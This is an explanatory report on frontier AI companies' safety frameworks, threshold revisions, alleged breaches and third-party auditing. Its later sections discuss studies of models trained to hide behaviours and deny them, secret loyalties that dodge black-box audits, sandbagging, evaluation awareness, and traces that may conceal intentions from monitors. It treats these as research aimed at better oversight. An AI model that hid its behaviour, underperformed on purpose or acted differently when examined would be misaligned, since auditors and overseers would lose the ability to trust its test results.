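Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score doesn't describe the current one.

No company scored above 22 per cent for defining its risk tolerance, and almost all scored below 10. Meta did best because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in each domain, such as widespread economic damage from scams. xAI quantifies the harm from misuse as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But none of the twelve companies combines severity with probability. A reader of xAI's framework can't tell whether the company would accept a one in ten chance of a hundred deaths or only one in a million.

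Audit scores vary more. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, got 90 per cent for external audit because it promises a yearly outside check of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic got 75 per cent for its compliance reviews. OpenAI got 50 per cent because it promises outside checks of its security and safeguards but not of its compliance. Internal audit was rarer. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent, and seven companies scored zero. All twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Some evaluators have since negotiated partial protection, as Apollo did with OpenAI.

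A company that adopted the best provision any developer had written for each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies could feasibly promise much more than they do. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75 against a median of 20. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI developers could adopt them without inventing anything. In risk analysis the company would score only 39, perhaps because nobody has developed good methods yet.

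However, the 54 per cent may make the industry look better than it is. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers. A company that is far from building a dangerous model gives up little by promising to stop if it builds one.

### The grader's value assumptions

Scorecards depend on value assumptions just as thresholds do. Stelling and colleagues weight their four areas equally. Someone who thinks committees matter little until a company has defined the danger might leave governance out. OpenAI would then overtake Anthropic, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, where they worked, helped write G42's framework, so G42's position deserves particular care.

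The choice of criteria matters as much as the weights. The researchers take nuclear power and aviation as their model, which assumes that AI companies owe the public a similar level of assurance. They also mark down words like "may" because they treat a framework mainly as a means of holding the company to account. They recognise that flexible wording could suit a framework meant to help a company learn as it goes. A developer with that aim could fairly complain that the scoring penalises it for not doing something it never set out to do.

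Companies also get credit for making a commitment, regardless of its quality. A company can score well by defining its thresholds clearly, even if they are far too high, or by promising an external audit, even if it hires an incompetent auditor. Some scores also depend on fine distinctions, such as the one between a criterion that is "partially addressed", which earns 25 per cent, and one that is "moderately addressed", which earns 50.

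Since every score is public, readers who dislike the weights can recalculate the totals. They can also look at the scores on single criteria, such as the twelve zeros on non-interference, which don't depend on the weights.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Only four of the index's 37 indicators concern safety frameworks. The rest cover risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and information sharing. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

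A small change in score can change a company's letter grade. The index uses the American grade system, in which a C+ starts at 2.3 points. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter edition to a C with a score of 2.28, missing a C+ by 0.02 points. Readers would learn very little from a headline about the downgrade, even though it would be accurate.

The index's overall scores depend on value judgments, such as how much weight to give existential safety. No company got better than a D+ in that domain, and six of the nine got an F. The scores of all three leading companies would rise if a grader who considered human extinction far-fetched dropped the domain, and would fall if a grader who considered extinction the main danger gave it most of the weight.

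The two scorecards also disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute grades Google DeepMind's framework slightly higher, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead overall. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues explain that they credit only what a framework commits the company to, and that Google DeepMind's wording leaves more to its discretion. Other graders, they say, also count safety research and published test results. These scores are not product certifications, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reminds buyers.

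### How commitments change between versions

Comparing successive versions of a framework shows whether a company is strengthening or weakening it, which a scorecard of one version can't show. The grader doesn't need an ideal standard to make this comparison. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

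Stelling and colleagues tracked two companies that revised their frameworks during the study. The table sets some of those changes beside Anthropic's.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, automated AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, who decides | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
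| xAI, outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to external red teams | No such commitment; xAI "may" show vetted red teams unredacted publications |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Two years of progress compressed into one, in wording open to two readings | The same, specified as progress in overall AI capabilities |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | The model can "significantly help" threat actors | The model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |

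Deleting "2x" makes the threshold harder to audit. If AI progressed 2.5 times as fast as in 2020–2024, Google DeepMind could hardly have denied under the earlier wording that the acceleration was substantial, but under the later wording it could dispute both the size of the change and the period to compare it with.

The xAI case is more troubling because of its timing. The company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. xAI may have had a good technical reason, but it didn't publish one. Stelling and colleagues complain that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or merely relaxed its standards.

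Anthropic does keep such a log, and publishes marked-up copies showing most of its edits, but readers still have to look closely. In May 2025, the company revised a footnote about who its security standard should protect against, and called the change minor. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended this to sophisticated insiders in general. This removed an important scenario from the standard, because a skilled employee acting alone is one of the more obvious candidates to steal a model.

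### Anthropic's two reworded thresholds

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists new wordings for two thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The new wordings had already taken effect in April and May.

Anthropic had been having difficulty with the research threshold for a while. On 10 February, it judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the version then in force, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy. The new text described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to progress in AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic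 specified that it meant capabilities, and said the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance.

The choice between the two readings can decide whether a company has reached the threshold. As an invented example, suppose half of all progress comes from researchers' work and half from extra computing power. If AI doubles what researchers get done, progress speeds up by only 50 per cent. The company has then reached the threshold if it refers to productivity, but not if it refers to capabilities. Anthropic may well have intended the capabilities reading all along, but that reading makes the threshold harder to reach.

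According to Constantin, Anthropic said in its August report that its research had become significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests no longer registered improvements because the models were already scoring near the top. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic declared the clarified threshold met, based on its forecast.

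The change to the weapons threshold is harder to describe as a clarification. The earlier text, which hugobowne's *CB Threat Models* gives more fully, concerned significant help to threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Under the new text, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout a weapon's development to meet the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic presented this as a clarification rather than a substantive revision, but in its own log the company wrote that it "revises" the threshold to follow the danger it has in mind more closely.

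Anthropic has a reasonable case for the new wording. A good search engine or a well-organised library might also "significantly help" a team of experts, so a threshold worded that way could apply to a model that added little danger. If the real obstacle for such a team is recruiting one of a few hundred top specialists, the threshold should be whether a model can do that specialist's work.

But significant help is much less than full substitution. A model that saved a capable team a year of failed experiments would help it enormously without replacing anyone. Constantin reports that Anthropic thinks its models may already give significant uplift to the relevant actors, yet do not meet the new threshold. That doesn't prove that they met the old threshold. Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be below the old threshold, partly because the model misjudged how complicated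 an experiment should be. Still, the new wording makes it much easier to conclude that the current models are below the threshold.

The general objection is that a threshold does not bind a company that moves it as its models get close. Companies set thresholds in advance because they can think more clearly about a danger before a valuable product depends on the answer. If a company rewrites the threshold once the product exists, its leaders decide based on what they want at that moment, as they would have with no threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz makes much the same point about Anthropic's policy as a whole, writing that since the company can change the contents at any time, "the central principle is trust".

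Supporters of revision reply that companies wrote the first thresholds before anyone had seen the models in question, so some were bound to be badly worded. Anthropic has always called its policy a living document. In February, when the company dropped its commitment to pause, Semafor quoted a board member who preferred more flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But a commitment to pause is meant to hold even when the company later wants to be released from it.

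An outsider can partly judge whether a company changed a threshold to correct it or to escape it. The simplest check is to apply the old and new wordings to the same model. If the verdict is the same, the change has not yet let anything through. If it differs, the company should explain why the old line was in the wrong place, preferably with reasons that would have been just as good before it built the model. It also helps to check what else changed. A company that raises a threshold while adding protections below it has a stronger case than one that also relaxes its safeguards. According to Constantin, Anthropic had also loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026.

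### Alleged breaches

When a company doesn't change its framework, outsiders can check its conduct against the text. In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its Preparedness Framework, and therefore California's new safety law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the model as the first the company treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

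The framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, the company said the model needed the safeguards only if its cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on extended tasks. OpenAI had set out this reading in the safety report it published with the model.

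Each side has a point. OpenAI wrote the framework and presumably knows what it meant, and it explained its reading publicly at release, before the accusation. But it published that explanation alongside the decision that depended on it, and a company that can settle an ambiguity then will be tempted to settle it in favour of releasing.

Under OpenAI's reading, whether the safeguards are required also depends on the model's autonomy. In the system card, the company advertises the model's capacity for "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This may fall well short of what the framework means by long-range autonomy, and a marketing phrase is poor evidence either way. An auditor would want to know how OpenAI measured autonomy, what result would have triggered the safeguards, and whether anyone at the company had written down the narrower reading before the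 model was ready.

Some breaches are easier to establish because the commitment is more concrete and doesn't depend on interpreting a word like "significant". xAI promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them.

Anthropic has also reported lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one domain had not been designed to show the safety margin its policy called for. It considered the risk minimal in every case. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that rushing makes tests worse. The explanation is sensible, and most companies have disclosed less. But the change relaxed a deadline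 the company had missed, and an outsider can't tell from the disclosure whether it considered hiring more testers instead.

### What companies do after an outsider finds a problem

Companies have been accused of breaking their promises, and evaluators also keep finding dangers in models that are already public. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence of whether these findings lead to any changes.

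Researchers gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports as adverse, meaning that each was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Using that standard makes the findings harder to dismiss, because they concern the kinds of danger that developers have said they take seriously.

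Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. They found a specific and proportionate public response to 25 of those 179, and none to the other 154 (86 per cent).

A company counts as having responded to a finding only if it took a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The measure must be in proportion to the problem, and the company must have documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Suppose an evaluator shows that a certain trick gets a model to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. This definition would treat the company's possible reactions as follows.

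| What the company does | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Blocks the trick and publishes a note crediting the evaluator | Yes, if the fix is in proportion to the danger |
| Blocks the trick and describes the fix without mentioning the evaluator's finding | No |
| Thanks the evaluator publicly and promises to "keep strengthening safeguards" | No |
| Blocks the trick the same afternoon and tells nobody | No |
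| Ignores the report | No |

The pathogen could still be a problem in only two of the four cases that don't count. A company may have good reason to stay silent, since describing a new filter in detail can help people get around it. It may have learned of the weakness from its own staff a month earlier and see no reason to credit anyone else. It may also have withdrawn the model, or rejected the finding after trying to reproduce it.

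The study therefore can't establish how often companies act. Documented responses set a minimum of 14 per cent of the significant findings, but the true share could be higher. If companies publicised half of their fixes, the 25 documented responses would imply about 50 fixes, or 28 per cent. If they publicised only a fifth, the total would be about 125, or 70 per cent. Nobody outside the companies knows which assumption is closer, so Casper and colleagues conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently, in a way that others can attribute and verify.

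An auditor could narrow the range with little effort by picking, say, 30 of the 154 findings at random and asking the companies concerned to show what they had done about each, and when. A company that had fixed most of them but not announced it could prove this without publishing any details of its filters.

Silence does harm even when the company has fixed the problem, because the evaluator doesn't know whether to test the model again and other developers with the same weakness don't learn about the fix. A company can also announce a safeguard that doesn't work, so a high rate of documented responses would not prove that the models were safer unless someone had checked that the safeguards worked.

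Casper and colleagues found slightly more documented effects on public policy, for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, though only one case involved binding action. They compare this with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and propose formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A much simpler rule would already improve the evidence by requiring companies to state, within a fixed time, whether they accept a finding and whether they have acted on it, even if they keep the method secret.

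### What public documents cannot reveal

Most of the evidence that would settle these disputes is inside the companies. In the OpenAI case, it would be an internal document, written before the release, that interprets the framework's wording. For Anthropic's weapons threshold, it would be the drafts and test results that staff had when they chose the new text. The drafts should discuss the scenario if staff rewrote the threshold because the scenario was flawed. But if they rewrote it because a model was about to cross it, they may have said so in a message or left no written record of the reason.

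Readers also can't tell from public documents whether a company is careful or only writes well. Stelling and colleagues admit that their method may underrate careful companies that write little and overrate careless ones that write well. Publishing more scorecards won't help, and could make the problem worse if companies learn which phrases earn marks.

Another difficulty is that most of the evidence against a company comes from its own disclosures. Outsiders learned from Anthropic that it had run contractor traffic without its bioweapon filters and had once tested a model three days late. A developer that disclosed nothing would have a cleaner public record. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports, but the August one moderately reassured him because it contained so much bad news. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he adds a condition that readers of the report cannot check: "if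 we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

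## Controlled experiments on threshold tests and on auditors

Experimenters can set the conditions they study, which readers of public documents can't do. If they plant a flaw in a model, they know what an auditor should find, and if they randomly assign who may use AI, they can measure how much it helps. Their results test assumptions that safety frameworks and audits rely on, though they don't reveal what any particular company is hiding.

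### Do test scores predict real-world help?

A threshold for biological weapons assumes a link between a model's test score and how much the model would help a person. Researchers call this help uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as a change in what people can do due to their access to AI. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Random assignment should make the two groups roughly alike at the start, so a large difference at the end probably comes from the AI.

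The laboratory trial whose result the forecasters misjudged is the largest public one of its kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual misuse filters. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each result came from.

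Only four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five in the other group. On the core task that most people managed, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

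The models may still have helped, despite this result. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the low rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result makes a very large effect unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

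Models of the same generation looked far more useful on computer-based tasks. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. Only 57 people took part, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice questions. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate what a novice can do with it, even on computer-based tasks.

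Many people attributed the gap between results on screen and in the laboratory to tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from doing the work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans add a second reason, that the models often gave bad advice. Their team from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with getting right an important planning step that needed only a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded.

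Those 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so giving everyone good advice might not have produced a 41 per cent success rate. But lack of practical skill was clearly not the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a developer that cites the 2025 trial to show that its current model is safe is relying partly on mistakes that have since disappeared.

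Amazon ran a bigger study on a model it had not yet released. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then used it to revise the plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to. The researchers decided in advance that the model would count as giving material help if, on at least one measure, it raised scores by at least a tenth of the scale, and by more than chance would explain, for both new and revised plans.

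Only the radiological plans met that standard, but the experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69 per cent of the chemical cases and 68 per cent of the radiological ones. A threshold based on instruction quality would have given the same result for both domains, whereas one based on what people achieved with the model gave different results. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and on a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

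Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are still expert opinions about what would happen. The decision rule also contains a value assumption. Gupta and colleagues required an effect in both comparisons and, because there were many measures, a stricter level of proof, which made false alarms less likely but missed dangers more likely. That tradeoff may be reasonable, but staff at the company that wanted to release the model helped choose the rule.

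Trials can also go out of date quickly, as RAND's work on hacking shows. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 157 people, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, half the participants attempted simulated attacks with AI and half without. The gains on complete attacks were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds.

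Less than a month after RAND published that result, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code with two newer models. It solved every one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, and its instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The trial had measured how much a chatbot helped a person do the work, but by April 2026 an agent could do almost all of it. The challenges had no defenders to notice an attack and respond, as real targets may, so the agents' success doesn't translate directly into successful crimes. Still, an auditor who had relied on the trial would have badly underestimated the danger.

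Full trials seem unlikely to keep up with releases. One of the people who ran the Active Site trial recalls, in lessons published by METR (2026), that companies launched four frontier models while it was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The post proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether developers are still interpreting the quicker tests correctly, and using the quicker tests for each release in between. This depends on the company being able to tighten its safeguards if a trial's results are worrying, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights.

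### Does more access find more problems?

Auditors generally want more access than developers offer. Researchers study how much difference access makes by running auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. In the game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the three teams with the model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a fourth team that could only query the model did not. That supports the case for access, but one failure is weak evidence, since the fourth team might have been less skilled or less lucky.

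Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran the game on a much larger scale by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard because a developer could easily dismiss a human auditor who listed ten suspicions if nine were false.

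Some of the tools were black-box, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. Others were white-box, meaning they read or altered its internal activity. The table lists a selection.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Kind of tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5 per cent |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | Black-box | 58.0 per cent |
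| A helper that has the model write the user's side of many conversations | Black-box | 53.2 per cent |
| A helper that supplies the first words of many of the model's answers | Black-box | 51.6 per cent |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3 per cent |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but they often reduced success on models with stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise for evidence, or saw the right evidence and failed to draw the conclusion. Access helps an auditor much less if they can't interpret what it reveals. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that internal access consistently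 helped auditors, but the best black-box methods helped more.

The three most successful tools still need more than a chat window, because they send the model text in unusual forms. A developer could easily block these forms while still claiming to have given auditors query access, so an auditor negotiating a contract should ask for them by name. The agent ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a team of specialists might learn far more from the audited model's internals.

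Query access worked even better in a simpler setting. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of models that predict how stroke patients will fare, for example by making a model underestimate the risk to a certain group. They mixed these with eight clean models and asked GPT-6 Astra to examine each one three times. They let it see only the predictions and didn't tell it about the planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. For two of the clean models, they also gave it the weights, and its descriptions of them became barely more accurate.

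However, many of the AI auditor's reports were false or trivial. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of these were present in the model but smaller than the preset minimum, while 15 per cent of all 1,089 described something that wasn't there. A short, careful list may therefore be more useful to a regulator than a long automated one. The stroke models also had only 25 inputs and did not actively conceal anything. A simple program written to look for the flaws found all 24.

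Black-box methods do much worse when a behaviour appears only in rare circumstances. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained a hidden loyalty into a model and gave auditors varying amounts of information about it. The standard black-box techniques detected nothing unless the auditors knew whom the model was loyal to. Real auditors would not know this, so a clean result would be very weak evidence that the model had no hidden loyalty.

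Auditing games also have rules that real developers need not follow. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors with access to a model's weights could tell if it was deliberately underperforming. It did not let the opposing team train its models to defeat white-box detectors, because the game was meant to represent a developer that keeps such detectors out of training. An auditor who plans to rely on a white-box detector should ask the company whether it has kept that detector out of training, since a detector that the model has trained against could falsely reassure the auditor.

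Researchers added the hidden behaviours in these games through brief extra training, and a flaw that developed over months of ordinary training might be easier or harder to find. The experiments also compare only kinds of access to the model, not what an auditor gains from documents and staff, which a compliance review depends on. A developer therefore can't fairly cite AuditBench as a reason to deny auditors access to its records.

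### Does the model behave the same when someone is examining it?

Even an auditor with good tools has to assume that the model behaves in a test much as it does elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can undermine this assumption. A model may simply have learned that certain kinds of questions call for caution, without any plan to deceive. But the same recognition would be very useful to a deceptive model.

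This can make a pass almost uninformative, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would misbehave in real use. The test catches a misbehaving model 80 per cent of the time, and a well-behaved model always passes. If the model passes, the auditor's estimate drops to about 2 per cent. Now suppose a misbehaving model recognises the test 90 per cent of the time and behaves well whenever it does. It will pass 92 per cent of the time, so a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9 per cent.

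In August 2026, Transluce published evidence that models' responses depend on who seems to be asking. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, each shown through an email address and a short note about the user. A quarter were well-known people in AI, a quarter were invented people with the same employers, and the rest were celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to borderline harmful requests.

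On average, the well-known people in AI made only a small difference. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it graded slightly more harshly. Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. With Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI, it was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effect.

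The invented employees shifted Claude's answers in the same direction as the famous ones, but by less. Affiliation alone may therefore have some influence, which is a problem for evaluators who work inside a company using its equipment and perhaps its email addresses. Tests that use made-up names and companies, however, could miss behaviour that a model shows only to people it recognises.

Zhong and colleagues then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the stated confidence of 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. The user's identity appeared in 30 per cent of the reasoning traces from the older Claude Opus 4.5, but in less than 3 per cent of those from the latest Claude and GPT models, even though their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63 per cent. For most new models, an auditor who finds no sign of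 recognition in the reasoning therefore learns very little about whether the model recognised the user.

These results fall short of showing that a model would cheat on a safety test. Most of the tasks asked for opinions and estimates, Zhong and colleagues did not regard the changes as obviously harmful, and recognising a person is different from recognising a test. But the study shows that models can adjust to an examiner without mentioning it. An auditor can check for this with fairly little effort by running the same test under three identities (a known evaluator, an unknown employee and an ordinary customer) and comparing the results.

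There is no agreed remedy for evaluation awareness. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, admits in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field". In the same article, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample what a model does when it doesn't think they are looking. Steinhardt replies that sampling ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right about the limits of the other's method, because real conversations are hard for a model to mistake for a test, but a company can't wait for someone to attempt a biological attack to see how its model responds.

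*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) suggests a use for white-box access that questioning can't replace. Auditors would train a small detector on the model's internal activity to see whether it could distinguish tests from real use. If the detector could, the model would have the information it needs to behave differently in tests, however well it scored. The auditors still wouldn't know whether the model acts on that information, but they would have reason to give a pass less weight.

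### Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

The evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their pollution. For some of these plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues spent two years assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund, and sending other people to re-check some of the readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The remaining plants kept the old arrangement for comparison.

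Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants received a false certificate of compliance. The plants also cut their pollution, which is the most encouraging result because it suggests that companies change their conduct when they can no longer count on a favorable report.

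Anthropic chose and pays Accenture, just as the Gujarat plants chose and paid their auditors. This similarity doesn't show that AI evaluators skew their findings. In Gujarat, the false reports were detectable because they clustered just under the limit, but there have been too few AI audits for anyone to look for such a pattern.

Other parts are harder to apply to AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and compare the result with the legal limit, but an AI auditor often has no such number and must judge whether safeguards are "sufficient". Random assignment works when many auditors can do the same job, which isn't yet true in AI. A developer could also deny access to an assigned auditor it disliked, at least while access is voluntary.

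The reform in Gujarat changed several things together, so Duflo and colleagues' main comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The re-checks may have mattered as much as the change in how auditors were paid, since an auditor who expects a second visit has a reason to be accurate whoever pays. People who want a shared fund for AI audits tend to concentrate on the money, but a fund could also arrange re-checks by having another team repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests. It could also occasionally give auditors a model with a hidden behaviour it had planted, and see whether they reported it.

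## Outside reviews of developers' own risk assessments

A risk report is a developer's argument about its own models, so an obvious check is to have an outsider review it along with the evidence behind it. METR has done this for Anthropic several times since 2025. It publishes the terms it worked under, so readers can also learn from its reviews how such checks work in practice. Anthropic volunteered for these reviews, and a less willing developer might be much harder to review.

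| Published | Subject | Non-public material METR received | Anthropic's power over METR's text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, one staff interview | Review before publication, meant to catch leaks | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report, draft of an internal review, written answers | Redaction and veto | Details in one minor criticism |
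| May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, monitoring results, an internal review, written answers | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August risk report | Internal version of the report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research section of the August risk report, and the pace of research at Anthropic | Private version of the report, training metrics, scores of unreleased models, about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

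### Two reports on sabotage

The first case was a pilot in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the exercise as practice for obligations the company might face later. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR.

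METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions that METR's verdict would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about scheming or deception in its reasoning traces. Such training might teach a model to stop writing down its intentions without giving them up, and anyone monitoring the traces would then see nothing wrong. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the traces was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of its risk report and later explained publicly how it had dealt with such pressure on three of its models.

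METR probably couldn't have discovered this alone. It had planned to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into the newer model. Pointed questions worked because Anthropic looked into them honestly and reported what it found, but a developer that wanted to mislead METR could have repeated its first answer.

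In the pilot, METR also set four tests for passages that a company cuts from a risk report:

- What kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
- Are its stated reasons sound?
- Do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
- Do they bear on any point where METR disagrees with the report?

METR found the cuts reasonable, but some removed details about differences between models that mattered to its verdict. It recommended that Anthropic summarise the removed passages, and Anthropic did.

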